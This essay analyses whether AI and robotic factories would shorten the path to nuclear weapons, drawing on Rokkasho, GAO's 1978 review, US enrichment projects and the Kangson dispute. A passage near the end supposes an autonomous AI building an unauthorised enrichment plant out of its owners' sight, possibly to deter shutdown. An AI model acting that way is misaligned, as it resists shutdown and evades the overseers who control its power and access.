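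Before 2011 most of the trouble was technical. Test operations began in 2006, and over the next two years the plant separated a few tonnes of plutonium, so it could do the basic work of handling spent fuel and extracting plutonium. The worst problem was the furnace that turns the waste into glass, which halted testing for about three and a half years. Radiation probably prolonged the stoppage, since nobody could go in and fix the furnace by hand, but it didn't cause the fault. In December 2025 the company said it would postpone confirming the furnace's performance until after the plant was complete, and the regulator may not accept that.

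After the Fukushima disaster, regulation became the main cause of delay. Japan tightened its safety standards, and the regulator did not finish reviewing the plant's basic design until 2020, when a more detailed review was still to come. The 27th postponement, in August 2024, came largely from the need to settle how the ground under the plant would behave in an earthquake, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The company's president later admitted a gap between what the company thought it had to explain and what the regulator wanted to know.

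The company finished its explanations on 8 June 2026, more than six months late. Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026) reported that the company would need another three or four months to prepare a corrected application, and that it was unclear when the review would end.

Delay also costs money, because the company has to maintain an idle plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) lists this upkeep among the reasons for a recent cost increase. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024) explains that electricity customers pay for it, through a fee their power companies owe whether or not the plant runs. It also says the project lacks independent oversight. The company therefore has less reason to hurry than one that would go bankrupt.

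Robots could have helped with perhaps one of these problems, the furnace. AI might have drafted better explanations for the regulator, but Japan would still have had to decide how much earthquake risk to accept. A secret weapons programme would not submit its plans to a safety regulator, so most of Rokkasho's delays since 2011 are weak evidence of how long such a programme would take.

Rokkasho is also enormous by the standards of a weapons programme. Its operator plans to process 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027, yielding 0.6 tonnes of plutonium, and to reach 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year in fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026)). The trouble with the furnace is the part of this history that applies best to other plants. Japan had bought or built nearly everything it needed, but the unreliable furnace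 kept the rest of the plant idle for years.

### The American dispute over small plants

In the late 1970s American officials argued about whether a country that wanted plutonium could quickly build a small reprocessing plant of its own. President Carter had halted commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, partly to discourage it abroad. If countries could quickly build small plants, stopping the spread of large commercial ones would protect the world less than he hoped.

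That August an American national laboratory circulated a memorandum estimating that a country could build a simple plant and start it up in four to six months. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed the claim the following year. *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978) considered whether countries without nuclear weapons could build such a plant at all, build it quickly, and keep it secret.

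GAO concluded that, given enough time, many of these countries had the technical ability or could acquire it. It found a "wide divergence of opinion" on speed, and judged four to six months "not highly probable" but credible in some circumstances. The agencies it consulted thought that building and running a plant would carry a substantial risk of detection. GAO accepted that detection had limits. Its findings on secrecy are the weakest part of the review because it had only restricted access to the relevant information.

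The memorandum's estimate was for a plant that had not been built, so it may leave out the months a real project spends finding out why something doesn't work. At Rokkasho, troubleshooting a single furnace took several years. But the countries in question would have wanted far less plutonium than Japan does and would have tolerated far worse reliability. A competent state would probably need much longer than the memorandum's estimate and far less than Rokkasho's 33 years, a range too wide to be much use for planning inspections.

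In 1978, when industrial robots were rare and could barely sense their surroundings, GAO concluded that many countries could separate plutonium if they took their time. That conclusion matters more here than GAO's judgement on speed. Robots would spare those countries some of the cost and some of the need for trained staff, but would make a bigger difference to a small state or a firm that had never employed a nuclear engineer.

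### What a newcomer would still need

A newcomer would also need spent fuel, and only about thirty countries have power reactors. A robotic industry might eventually build a reactor, but it would have to run long enough for plutonium to form, and reactors are harder to hide than centrifuge plants. Enrichment uses mined uranium instead, so robotic factories would probably spread enrichment more than plutonium separation.

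Countries with spent fuel generally hold it under safeguards. Fuel assemblies are easy to inspect because they are large, separate objects that inspectors can count. Rokkasho's plan implies that plutonium makes up less than 1 per cent of the fuel by weight, so anyone diverting fuel would have to move a lot of it to get a little plutonium. Robots could move the fuel, but the inspectors' count would still be short by the same amount.

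The newcomer's chemical plant would also have to work, and AI has had little practice diagnosing slow faults in any plant, let alone one where mistakes contaminate the equipment. Robots that could enter shielded areas would make mistakes easier to fix. This could greatly help a weak organisation, which might otherwise lose its only plant to the first serious leak.

For states with power reactors, a capable chemical industry and a large stock of spent fuel, however, radiation has never been the barrier to separating plutonium, and cheaper robots would change their options only modestly. GAO drew a similar lesson in 1978, saying the memorandum had underlined the importance of deterring countries from diverting their spent fuel.

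## How much faster could robots build and start up a plant?

Enriching uranium and separating plutonium both require a large plant. Robots could build one sooner, but mainly by shortening the stages in which labour causes the delay, and those may be a small part of the total time. In June 2025 the American company BWX Technologies (BWXT) began building a factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to make gas centrifuges for the government. It was operating by January 2026, seven months later, according to Nuclear News' *BWXT’s Centrifuge Manufacturing Development Facility opens in Oak Ridge* (2026). The government does not expect to need the enriched uranium until the 2040s.

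The project began in 2016 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), which designed the centrifuge. Its engineers spent the first four years building secure facilities and demonstrating a laboratory cascade, according to ORNL's *DUECE to restore US uranium enrichment capability*. They had a machine that met the government's requirements by the end of 2021 and released the first version of the chosen design in 2024. They plan to keep running and improving it into the early 2030s. BWXT should then have a pilot plant working elsewhere in Tennessee by the mid-2030s.

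If the project ends in 2040, the seven months spent building the factory will be about 2 per cent of its 24 years, so robots that put up the building overnight would have made almost no difference to when the uranium arrives. The factory was also cheap compared with the government's $1.5 billion contract with BWXT. Area Development's *BWXT Plans Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Manufacturing Operations* (2025) put the planned investment at $45 million or more.

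These dates make the project look technically harder than it is, because the government planned it around when it would need the uranium and pays for ORNL's work year by year. A government in a hurry could have done several of the steps at once. But most of the time is going into developing and testing a machine, and faster construction would not shorten that work.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

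Suppose a project takes *T* years, a share *p* of that time is compressible, and the compressible work then goes *k* times faster. The new length is:

T' = T[(1 − p) + p/k]

If robots could do 60 per cent of a five-year project ten times faster, the project would take 5 × (0.4 + 0.06) = 2.3 years. Even infinitely fast robots would need two years, because the other 40 per cent would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

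Increasing the speed-up beyond tenfold therefore saves little time. Going from ten to a hundred shortens the project from 2.3 years to 2.03. If robots could speed up 80 per cent of the work, a tenfold speed-up would shorten it to 1.4 years.

Some stages of a project can be shortened more than others. The figures below are for an imaginary paper mill and add up to the same five years.

| Stage | What often sets its length | Months now | Compressible months | Months after a tenfold speed-up |
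|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineering work, tests, permission | 12 | 9 | 3.9 |
| Site work and building | Labour, concrete hardening | 12 | 9 | 3.9 |
| Equipment manufacture | Suppliers' capacity, precision work | 18 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Installation | Labour, cramped spaces | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Commissioning | Testing, faults that appear slowly | 12 | 2 | 10.2 |
| Total | | 60 | 36 | 27.6 |

Production starts when commissioning ends. Commissioning takes a fifth of the original project and more than a third of the faster one.

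In the table, each stage starts only when the one before it is finished, but real builders try to overlap them. If the equipment makers start as soon as the design is ready, while the building goes up, the mill takes 48 months instead of 60, even without robots. With the tenfold speed-up as well, it takes just under 24 months. The minimum falls from 24 months to 21, because the fixed part of the building work now happens while the equipment is being made.

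Once stages overlap, using robots for construction helps only if the other stages speed up too. If robots finished the mill in four months but the equipment still took 18, the project would take just as long as before. If automated factories cut the equipment time to about seven months, the robots would have to finish the mill in that time too, or they would delay the project. BWXT's factory took about seven months.

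Commissioning can overlap with construction too. According to the Construction Industry Institute's *Planning construction activity to support the startup process*, teams begin checking completed systems when construction is about 70 to 85 per cent finished. But a company that orders equipment before it finishes testing the design may have to scrap some of that equipment. Automated factories would make this less of a problem because they could make replacements quickly, so robots might encourage more overlap as well as faster work.

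### Robots on building sites

Construction robots have mostly been small machines that repeat one task, but Thibault (2026) says in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* that this is beginning to change. Obando (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* that excavators fitted with the company's equipment now dig without an operator on American infrastructure projects.

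The clearest measured gain comes from solar farms. At the Bellefield project, a company named Maximo used four robots to place panels alongside skilled workers. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that crews installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate. Maximo says in PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* that its robots also work at a steadier pace than human crews, and that it can take on a larger project just by adding more robots.

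The solar figure measures output per worker, so a builder could use the gain to finish in half the time or to employ half as many people. It is also a best result, and solar farms suit robots unusually well because they consist of thousands of identical panels on open ground. An industrial plant has pipes, cables and machines that must fit together indoors. Even if robots did all the compressible building and installation work in the imaginary mill twice as fast, and the stages did not overlap, they would save only six and a half months out of 60.

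Prefabrication can save time without robots on the site. ORNL's *Four ways 3D printing innovations are fueling future nuclear energy* reports that researchers designed, printed and began using large plastic moulds for concrete in 14 days, for a demonstration reactor that the American company Kairos Power is building. The usual steel moulds are slow and expensive to make. Kairos Power has also tried assembling shielding from precast 45-ton concrete pieces, and plans to use the method in its reactor buildings to speed up assembly.

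Concrete needs time to harden, however fast the builders are. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder treats this as one of several physical limits and allows about two weeks for precast pieces. But the pieces can harden while builders do other work, so good planning can remove much of the delay.

How much time robots could save also depends on which builders they are compared with. Most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, and Binder expects robot crews to need three to six months. That would be much faster than the average builder, but at most twice as fast as the best builders, such as those who built Tesla's Shanghai factory.

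### Waiting for equipment

Buyers of industrial equipment often wait in a queue for longer than their order takes to make. According to Binder's figures, a large electrical transformer takes about three months to make, but customers wait years for one. A country with its own automated factories could put its order first. But if every factory were expanding at once, there might instead be a queue for whichever component was hardest to make.

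Some machines take months to build even without a queue. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that assembling one of the most advanced machines for printing patterns on computer chips takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the customer's factory. The estimate assumes that AI does all the engineering and planning but has no humanoid robots for the physical work, so a robotic industry might be faster. The essay's author could not trace the assembly time to a single reliable source.

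Commercial enrichment companies are expanding quickly in the United States, and their plans show how much existing facilities help. Urenco is adding eight cascades to an existing building in New Mexico between 2025 and 2027. The fourth began production in March 2026 and the fifth in June (World Nuclear News, *More new capacity online at US uranium enrichment plant*, 2026). The sixth had started by October, and Urenco says the work is ahead of schedule and on budget (World Nuclear News, *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project*, 2026).

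A new plant on the same site will take much longer. Urenco announced it in June 2026, intends to start construction in 2029 and expects the first of the plant's 24 cascades to begin production in 2032. It will install the rest through 2036. The company is allowing about six years before any output, even though it already has the technology, the site and experienced staff.

Urenco has little reason to go faster than its customers want. Its chief executive said customers had asked for the original plant and backed it with long-term contracts, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity* (2026). The new plant will support 300 to 600 jobs at the peak of construction and 70 in long-term operation. Robots could therefore replace many workers during construction, but few once the plant is running.

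Centrus, whose Ohio centrifuge project was in trouble in 2012 when the company had a different name, has shortened its schedule even more. It now aims to install 96 cascades by 2033, 13 years earlier than it previously estimated, which would take about seven years from now instead of 20 (World Nuclear News' *Centrus accelerates enrichment expansion plans* (2026)). The company attributes the change to more manufacturing capacity, modular construction, better procurement and firm customer commitments, with some help from AI.

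Centrus gave this forecast to investors and does not expect commercial production until 2029. If the forecast proves right, the old estimate had little to do with how fast anyone could build centrifuges. Orders and money could shorten the schedule nearly threefold without a robotic industry.

Labour and equipment supply seem to limit Centrus. It now expects to hire at least 225 more people at its centrifuge factory in 2026, up from a planned 100, and a similar number at the enrichment site. It also bought a supplier of major centrifuge components for about $116 million. Automated factories could help with both problems. But one of its executives told investors that "we are not starting from zero", and credited the company's position to decades of work and billions of dollars. He also said each round of making and installing machines teaches the company how to do the next one faster. A newcomer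 with the same robots would lack that experience.

### Permission and secrecy

Robots cannot license a plant, but a government can choose to license one faster. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a plant in Kentucky where Global Laser Enrichment plans to enrich uranium with lasers. The review took 16 months, half as long as past reviews of commercial enrichment plants (World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant*, 2026). The NRC aims to finish its technical review of another company's centrifuge plant in 12 months (World Nuclear News' *US enrichment plant begins accelerated review*).

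During the review, GLE completed a large demonstration of its technology and began preparing the site. *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) reports that the company plans to start construction in 2027 and production in 2030. GLE has not yet made a final decision to invest. It still has to scale up its technology, so an instant licence would probably have saved much less than 16 months.

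A secret government programme could skip public licensing, but it would still have to build a plant that worked. Safety reviewers sometimes notice engineering mistakes, and without independent reviewers the programme might find them later, when they are harder to fix.

Secrecy also creates extra work. GLE's technology is partly classified, so the company had to write separate plans for protecting classified information and transporting classified items. The NRC gave it until March 2026 to submit them and warned that missing the deadline could prolong the review. The NRC issued the licence two months early, so these requirements evidently caused no serious delay. But GLE was protecting only some details of a publicly known project, which is much easier than hiding the whole project.

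A programme whose existence is secret has fewer people and suppliers to choose from, and its engineers cannot freely ask outsiders for help. If managers keep teams apart, one team may spend months on a problem that another has already solved. These difficulties are greatest when the design is new and mistakes are common. Automation could ease some of them because fewer people would need to know about the programme, but it would not replace advice from engineers who had built such a plant before.

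Secret projects can be fast. The Manhattan Project built enormous enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in about two years while keeping their purpose secret from most of the people who worked there, but it had first call on American industry during a world war. A small state building in secret would not have those resources. Losing outside help could easily add more time than avoiding licensing would save, though there are no good data on the size of either effect.

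### Could AI shorten commissioning?

Commissioning can take far longer than construction. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981) examined steel-casting plants that used a new process. It measured start-up from the first good product to regular operation at full capacity, and found that six years was "not unusual" for technologically new plants. A plant can produce a lot during those years, so a government estimating how much warning it would have should not wait for signs of full capacity.

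New industrial processes have often cost more and performed worse than their planners expected. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) studied this problem in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, using confidential data on 44 plants built by 34 oil, chemical and mineral companies. The study predates modern computer simulation, which should help today's engineers avoid some of these problems.

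AI simulation could shorten commissioning by moving part of it earlier. Engineers could test the control software on a simulated plant while the real one was still being built. An AI operator could rehearse thousands of start-ups and breakdowns, much as the JARVIS agent found five defects in its circuit-board job before it used any tools. Once the plant was running, the AI could compare sensor readings with the simulation and look for the cause of any difference.

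Better planning by people has brought only modest gains. The Construction Industry Institute's *Decrease startup time, increase bottom line* attributes a 7.9 per cent improvement in owners' schedules to thorough start-up planning. AI might do much better, because it could check far more combinations of faults than a planning team can. Based on the fastest times that industry has already shown to be possible, Binder assumes that advanced AI would cut commissioning times to roughly a third, although physical processes such as curing furnace linings would still need their minimum time.

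In the imaginary mill, commissioning three times faster would take four months instead of 12. With overlapping stages and the tenfold speed-up elsewhere, the whole project would then take about 17 and a half months instead of just under 24. That saves more than twice as much time as making all the compressible work instantaneous. If Binder is right, AI that can diagnose problems in a new plant would shorten the project more than faster construction robots would.

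A threefold cut in time is more plausible for a second plant than for the first, because a newcomer has no operating records to correct its simulation. AI could still narrow down the possible causes of a fault in a first plant, but if two explanations predict the same readings for the next month, the operators have to wait that long or design a better test.

ORNL has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and says it uses advances in computing to improve its centrifuges. It still plans to run real machines for years before BWXT installs them in the pilot plant. The laboratory wrote its long-range plan in 2020, so the schedule does not reflect what recent AI can do. If ORNL shortened those trials because of AI, that would be good evidence that simulation had begun to replace slow physical testing.

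## Would energy use or plant size still be a limit?

An enrichment plant also needs electricity, and in the first few decades of the nuclear age it needed so much that few countries could run one. The United States relied mainly on gaseous diffusion for its early enrichment. In this process, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each barrier separates the isotopes very little, so the gas must cross a great many, and the compressors use an enormous amount of power.

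Running France's diffusion plant at Tricastin at full capacity took three of the four nuclear power reactors beside it, according to CPDP's *Projet Georges Besse II*, a file for a public debate about replacing the plant. The centrifuge plant that replaced it uses a fiftieth of the electricity, according to *Managing the facilities life cycle*, a page from its operator, Orano. The new plant's smaller capacity exaggerates the difference, but the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives about the same ratio for equal amounts of enrichment. On the association's figures, enriching a large reactor's fuel by diffusion takes about 4 per cent of the electricity that the reactor generates, while centrifuges take less than 0.1 per cent.

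The early dominance of diffusion was partly an accident. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, describes Kemp's conclusion that wartime industry could have made a working centrifuge. The Manhattan Project had given all its centrifuge work to one laboratory, which never found a reliable design. The changes that later made centrifuges reliable used engineering older than the project. The huge demand for power therefore came from diffusion, the method that happened to succeed first.

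Energy use and plant size were never an absolute barrier. In 1959 an American official predicted that China would not have diffusion technology for many years, which the National Security Archive notes was a mistake. But diffusion plants used enough power to make them conspicuous. During the Cold War, a Soviet magazine published a photograph taken inside an electrical station near Sverdlovsk. Wellerstein recounts that the CIA spent several months matching a switching board in the picture to known users of electricity and found a great deal of power it could not account for, which led it to a diffusion plant it had not known about.

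Centrifuges made enrichment plants less conspicuous and cheaper to run. They also made small plants practical, because an operator can start with a modest number of machines and add more later. In its 1960 study, Union Carbide expected a small centrifuge plant to be "difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country". Since then, neither electricity use nor building size has been much of an obstacle to a small weapons programme, and robots would not change that.

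### Power for a whole economy

A fast-growing robotic industry would need far more power than the centrifuges it might make. Nearly every factory needs electricity, so total output cannot outpace the power supply for long. In Binder's model, the power supply takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

A single project needs only a share of that supply. Suppose a country's electricity supply doubles in four years, and a new factory needs an extra fraction *s* of what the country generates now. If the factory gets all the new power, it has to wait:

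waiting time = 4 × log₂(1 + *s*) years

The wait for power would be about two days for a factory that needs a thousandth of the country's present supply. A diffusion plant in a small country might need half as much power as the country already generates, and the wait would be more than two years. A government could avoid the wait by taking power from other users, which would be easy for the factory but ruinous if done for the diffusion plant. High electricity prices wouldn't stop the factory either, because electricity would be a small part of its costs.

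Energy could still delay a small state indirectly. If the state wanted to make its own machine tools and specialty materials before it built centrifuges, it would need power for smelters, workshops and the computers that ran them. If its electricity supply grew slowly at first, it would depend on foreign suppliers for longer. But it would not have to automate its whole economy to end that dependence, and it could import power equipment without arousing much suspicion.

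Rising demand for energy might even help enrichment spread. Binder expects that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would turn to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. If electricity supply quadrupled in six years and nuclear power kept its present share, the world would need about four times as much enrichment, assuming the new reactors used similar fuel. The World Nuclear Association's table, based mainly on a 2023 forecast, shows enrichment capacity growing by only 14 per cent between 2022 and 2030.

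Some of the countries building reactors would want to enrich their own fuel. Wood and colleagues calculate that even if enriching at home cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10 per cent more, which they call a small premium for energy security. Solar power might meet most of the new demand instead, but a government that wanted an enrichment plant would have a better civilian reason to build one than most governments have today.

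### What analysts can see from outside

Power use, heat and buildings matter more today as signs of a plant than as obstacles to building one. Almost all the electricity a factory uses ends up as heat, so a plant that uses a lot of power also gives off a lot of heat. Reactors are even easier to spot because they generate so much heat. In December 2023 the IAEA had no inspectors in North Korea, but it saw steam and melting ice where a new reactor there discharged water into a river, and concluded that the reactor had started up. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes these observations.

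Experts disagree about whether heat can reveal a centrifuge plant. Wood and colleagues argued in 2008 that such plants use too little power to be detected by their heat, and can look like any other industrial building. Montgomery, responding to fears about 3D printing, says that a building full of printed centrifuges gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. Montgomery also says that heat allowed the probable discovery of a secret North Korean plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang.

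Heat played a smaller part in that discovery, according to The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018). Press reports in mid-2018 had revealed that American intelligence called a secret enrichment site Kangson, an old name for Chollima, an industrial town known for its steelworks. This gave a team led by Jeffrey Lewis, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute in California, a small area to search.

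Lewis's team worked largely by elimination. It reviewed North Korean propaganda footage of leaders touring factories around Chollima, and found only one large site that never appeared. The site had a perimeter wall and a monument of a kind often put up after a leader's visit. In eight winter satellite images, the roof of its main hall was free of snow while nearby roofs were white. Lewis still said the team could not tell whether the site was an enrichment plant, only that it had several features expected of one and none that obviously did not fit. An American official separately confirmed that this was the place intelligence agencies called Kangson.

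Heat therefore supported the identification, but the team already knew where to look from the name. The main building had been standing since early 2003, but according to a source quoted by The Diplomat, American intelligence agencies noticed construction at the site in 2007 and did not suspect a nuclear purpose until 2010.

### The argument over Kangson

Two years later, *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, argued that the main hall at the same site looked more like a machine workshop, possibly one that made centrifuge parts. The site seemed to lack the cooling equipment and supporting buildings that known enrichment plants have. Walls and monuments are common at important North Korean sites of every kind, so they were weak evidence of enrichment.

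The missing snow was also ambiguous. Lewis thought the plant might have started operating as early as 2003, because there was no snow on the finished roof that winter. 38 North noted that some snow had already melted in January 2003, while workers were still building the interior. A warm roof shows only that there is activity inside the building, as there is in most factories.

Officials weren't certain either. A source familiar with American intelligence told Reuters that there were reasons to believe Kangson was enriching uranium, but that the evidence was not conclusive (*Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*). In its 2024 report, the IAEA still wrote only that the site "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the known enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and that it could not confirm the purpose of any North Korean facility without access.

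North Korea largely settled the question in September 2024, more than 20 years after construction began at Kangson, when its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges. Analysts compared the photographs with satellite images and concluded that they probably came from Kangson, where workers had extended the main building earlier that year (NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024)). 38 North's case, though careful, was therefore probably wrong.

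The dispute also affected estimates of North Korea's arsenal. In 2017 American military intelligence estimated that the country had enough fissile material for at least 60 weapons and was adding enough for 12 a year. According to The Diplomat, that figure was based on the assumption that Kangson was enriching uranium. If the building had been a workshop, the estimate would have been too high. Those who believed it was an enrichment plant also differed about its output. Lewis's team inferred from the size of the hall that Kangson could make about 20 per cent more highly enriched uranium than Yongbyon, while American intelligence put its output at twice Yongbyon's.

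A plant's size is still an uncertain guide to its output. In April 2026 analysts pointed to generators, fuel tanks and cooling units at the new Yongbyon building as signs that it might be an enrichment plant. Based on the building's external features, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi expected a significant increase in enrichment capacity, but he said the increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

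Once analysts had Kangson as a model, they recognised the next plant much sooner. By 9 June 2025, less than six months after work began on the Yongbyon building, Grossi had told the IAEA's board that it had "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant", according to CSIS. North Korea published photographs of the interior a year later, and the Arms Control Association reported that Grossi said they were consistent with what the agency had observed from outside. Reuters reports that the agency used those photographs to identify the building as the site's second enrichment facility.

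American intelligence had taken about seven years to suspect the finished building at Kangson. But analysts had two advantages at Yongbyon that they lacked at Kangson. They were already watching the nuclear complex where the building stood, and the building resembled a plant they already knew.

### Would ordinary factories provide cover?

A country full of automated factories would contain many more buildings that look like Kangson. Union Carbide raised this worry in 1960 in its remark about industrial countries. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's post similarly wrote that any particular building could hold looms as easily as centrifuges.

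Lewis's search by elimination worked because Chollima had few large sites to rule out. It would have been much harder if the town had gained a dozen new factories every year. Leaders would not have toured them all, and many might have run day and night, had warm roofs and guarded their products from competitors. New construction is often the first thing a satellite analyst sees, and fast growth would also make it stand out less.

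Suppose a country has one hidden enrichment plant, and analysts search for it using a sign that it shares with one in every 100 ordinary factories. If the country has 1,000 ordinary factories, the analysts are left with 11 candidates, which inspectors could visit, but if it has 100,000, they are left with 1,001. Even with the authority of the UN Security Council, inspectors in Iraq covered 141 sites in the months before the 2003 invasion.

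The opposing view is that analysts would have better tools by then and could combine more kinds of evidence. In the same example, a second sign shared by the plant and one in 100 ordinary factories would cut the 1,001 candidates to about 11, if the two signs were unrelated. 38 North likewise recommends combining satellite images with purchases, scientific publications and intelligence. But the signs are often related. A busy, well-guarded factory with its own cooling equipment would show several at once.

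Montgomery expects AI to find anomalies in large datasets for people to check, and thinks it could identify likely centrifuge production sites. Volunteers and independent researchers have already used commercial satellite images to find missile fields in the Gobi Desert that China had not announced. If AI greatly reduced the work involved in that kind of search, analysts could examine every new factory in a country, not just those they had been tipped off about. The AI that ran the factories would also be good at telling industrial buildings apart.

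The early trials that Montgomery describes had mixed results. In one, software that searched news articles for signs of proliferation failed to spot known cases. That was several years ago, and current models would probably do much better with text. But they would have few confirmed enrichment plants to learn from in satellite images, and experts argued for years about one of them, Kangson. AI can also produce convincing fake pictures, as Montgomery warns, which matters because North Korea's own photographs did much to settle that argument.

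Better software can only use information that exists, and at Kangson the decisive information came from defectors, intelligence agencies and North Korean propaganda, not satellites. More factories would not make a defector's testimony less useful or stop an official from leaking a name. They would hinder analysts most where there was no such lead and analysts had to search a whole country for its first plant.

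## Who would have such factories, and would they use them for weapons?

Analysts could watch two or three countries with automated factories much more closely than a hundred. The number of countries with such factories would depend on whether the first owners sold the machines and how easily others could copy them.

### Would the factories spread?

Commercial incentives favour the spread of robotic factories to many countries. Robots are cheap for industrial equipment. Davidson and Hadshar assume a price of $100,000 for a humanoid, so 5,000 of them would cost $500 million, which many small states could afford. A manufacturer that sold only at home would give up most of its possible customers. Binder thinks many countries have the raw materials for an enormous industrial base. Allison and Herzog say that technologies useful to a nuclear programme now come largely from private companies around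 the world, and less and less from national weapons laboratories.

AI may be as hard to contain as the robots. A forum post, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, points out that the cost of training an advanced AI system falls quickly as algorithms improve. If governments let such systems spread before trying to restrict them, they would have to police many more people, so enforcement would be more intrusive and less effective.

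On the other hand, a few countries and companies control much of what an automated factory needs. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and robot makers depend heavily on Chinese sensors and actuators. If a factory's AI runs in someone else's data centre, the supplier can turn it off. The first owners might also prefer to keep their robots. If a robot pays for itself within months, its maker may earn more by using it than by selling it, at least while robots are scarce.

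The country that leads in AI might come to dominate the world through economic growth alone. Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger of two separate economies pulls ahead, so a country with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest even if it stopped trading with them. Davidson thinks it plausible that the United States could pass that threshold because of its lead in AI. Trade would complicate this, since technology tends to spread to trading partners.

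In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argues that even a small nation could do this with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The leader in AI might not be the leader in industry. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build factories.

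These arguments are about relative power, and a weapons programme depends more on absolute size. Take two countries whose industries start out equal and double every *d* years, one of which begins *h* years before the other. Then:

leader's industry ÷ follower's industry = 2^(*h*/*d*)

If industry doubles every year, a leader with a three-year head start stays eight times as large as the follower. But the follower reaches any given size only three years after the leader, and a centrifuge plant needs a certain amount of industry, regardless of its share of the world's total. The leader therefore could not keep weapons out of the follower's reach by growth alone. It would have to use its position to withhold chips, AI models or machines, or to threaten anyone who misused them.

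Automated factories would probably belong to a few owners at first and spread later, as software leaked, components became cheaper and the early owners found buyers. Nobody knows how long this early period would last, but it would be the easiest time to agree on rules, because there would be few owners to persuade.

### What different owners would gain

Most large industrial states either have nuclear weapons or could have made them decades ago. Automated factories would mainly let the United States, Russia and China produce more warheads sooner. Montgomery similarly concludes that advanced nuclear states are best placed to use 3D printing, so the main risk is that they improve their own arsenals.

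Germany and Japan have the industry but no bomb. They could probably make the equipment and run a plant, but there is much less reason to think they would seek a weapon, because they have treaty commitments, an American security guarantee and a lot of trade to lose. Montgomery suggests that a country like this might deter its enemies better by showing off its manufacturing capacity and staying non-nuclear than by rushing to build a bomb. It could change its mind if it stopped trusting its allies, and automated factories would leave other countries less time to dissuade it.

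Small states would gain the most, since they now import nearly all their advanced equipment. For them, the most doubtful claim is that they could run a working plant, which Libya could not do even though it had the equipment. A small state would also be easier to attack or cut off from trade than a large one, especially if it still depended on foreign AI or chips.

Research that Montgomery cites suggests that non-military regimes in which one ruler dominates the institutions pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they govern badly. AI that could manage an engineering project well would make such failures less likely, though the ruler could still ignore its advice, as Hussein Kamel ignored how long his engineers needed.

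A private company would have little use for a nuclear weapon. It could not sell one openly, and threatening someone with one would make it an enemy of every government, including its own. But it might want the money from supplying someone who did want a weapon, as businesses in Khan's network had. An automated supplier could do this work with fewer employees, leaving fewer people who might object. Its government would have a duty to stop it, but might be too weak to do so or might itself be the customer.

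In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that AI companies might use superintelligent technology to undermine democratic processes. A company that became powerful enough to resist its government might conceivably want a nuclear deterrent, but it would probably have quicker ways to get what it wanted than building an enrichment plant.

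Davidson also warns of AI systems that act against human interests. Allison and Herzog exclude autonomous AI with its own goals from their analysis because they consider it a different class of risk. If such a system already ran general-purpose factories, it would have much of the equipment and perhaps the skill, so the first two claims could be more plausible for it than for a small state. Its motives are the hardest part to judge. Governments have wanted nuclear weapons for security and status, and there is no particular reason to expect a machine to have the same motives. An AI system might want to deter people from shutting it down, or it might misunderstand an instruction, but nobody has historical evidence about either.

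An AI system trying to make nuclear weapons without authorisation would still need uranium, a site and a long time without interference. Its owners would control the power supply, pay the bills and be able to enter the building. If they didn't notice an unauthorised plant while it was being built and commissioned, they would already have lost control of a large part of their industry. That would be an emergency whatever the factories were making, and a system with that much freedom might find other weapons easier to make. An AI system acting on its own is therefore less likely to make nuclear weapons than a government that uses AI deliberately.

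### Why so few capable states have wanted a bomb

Many more countries have been able to make nuclear weapons than have made them, and the gap has grown. Montgomery quotes Hymans, who asked, "Why are there so few nuclear weapons states?" Even the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought the spread of nuclear weapons could be a good thing, called that spread "glacial".

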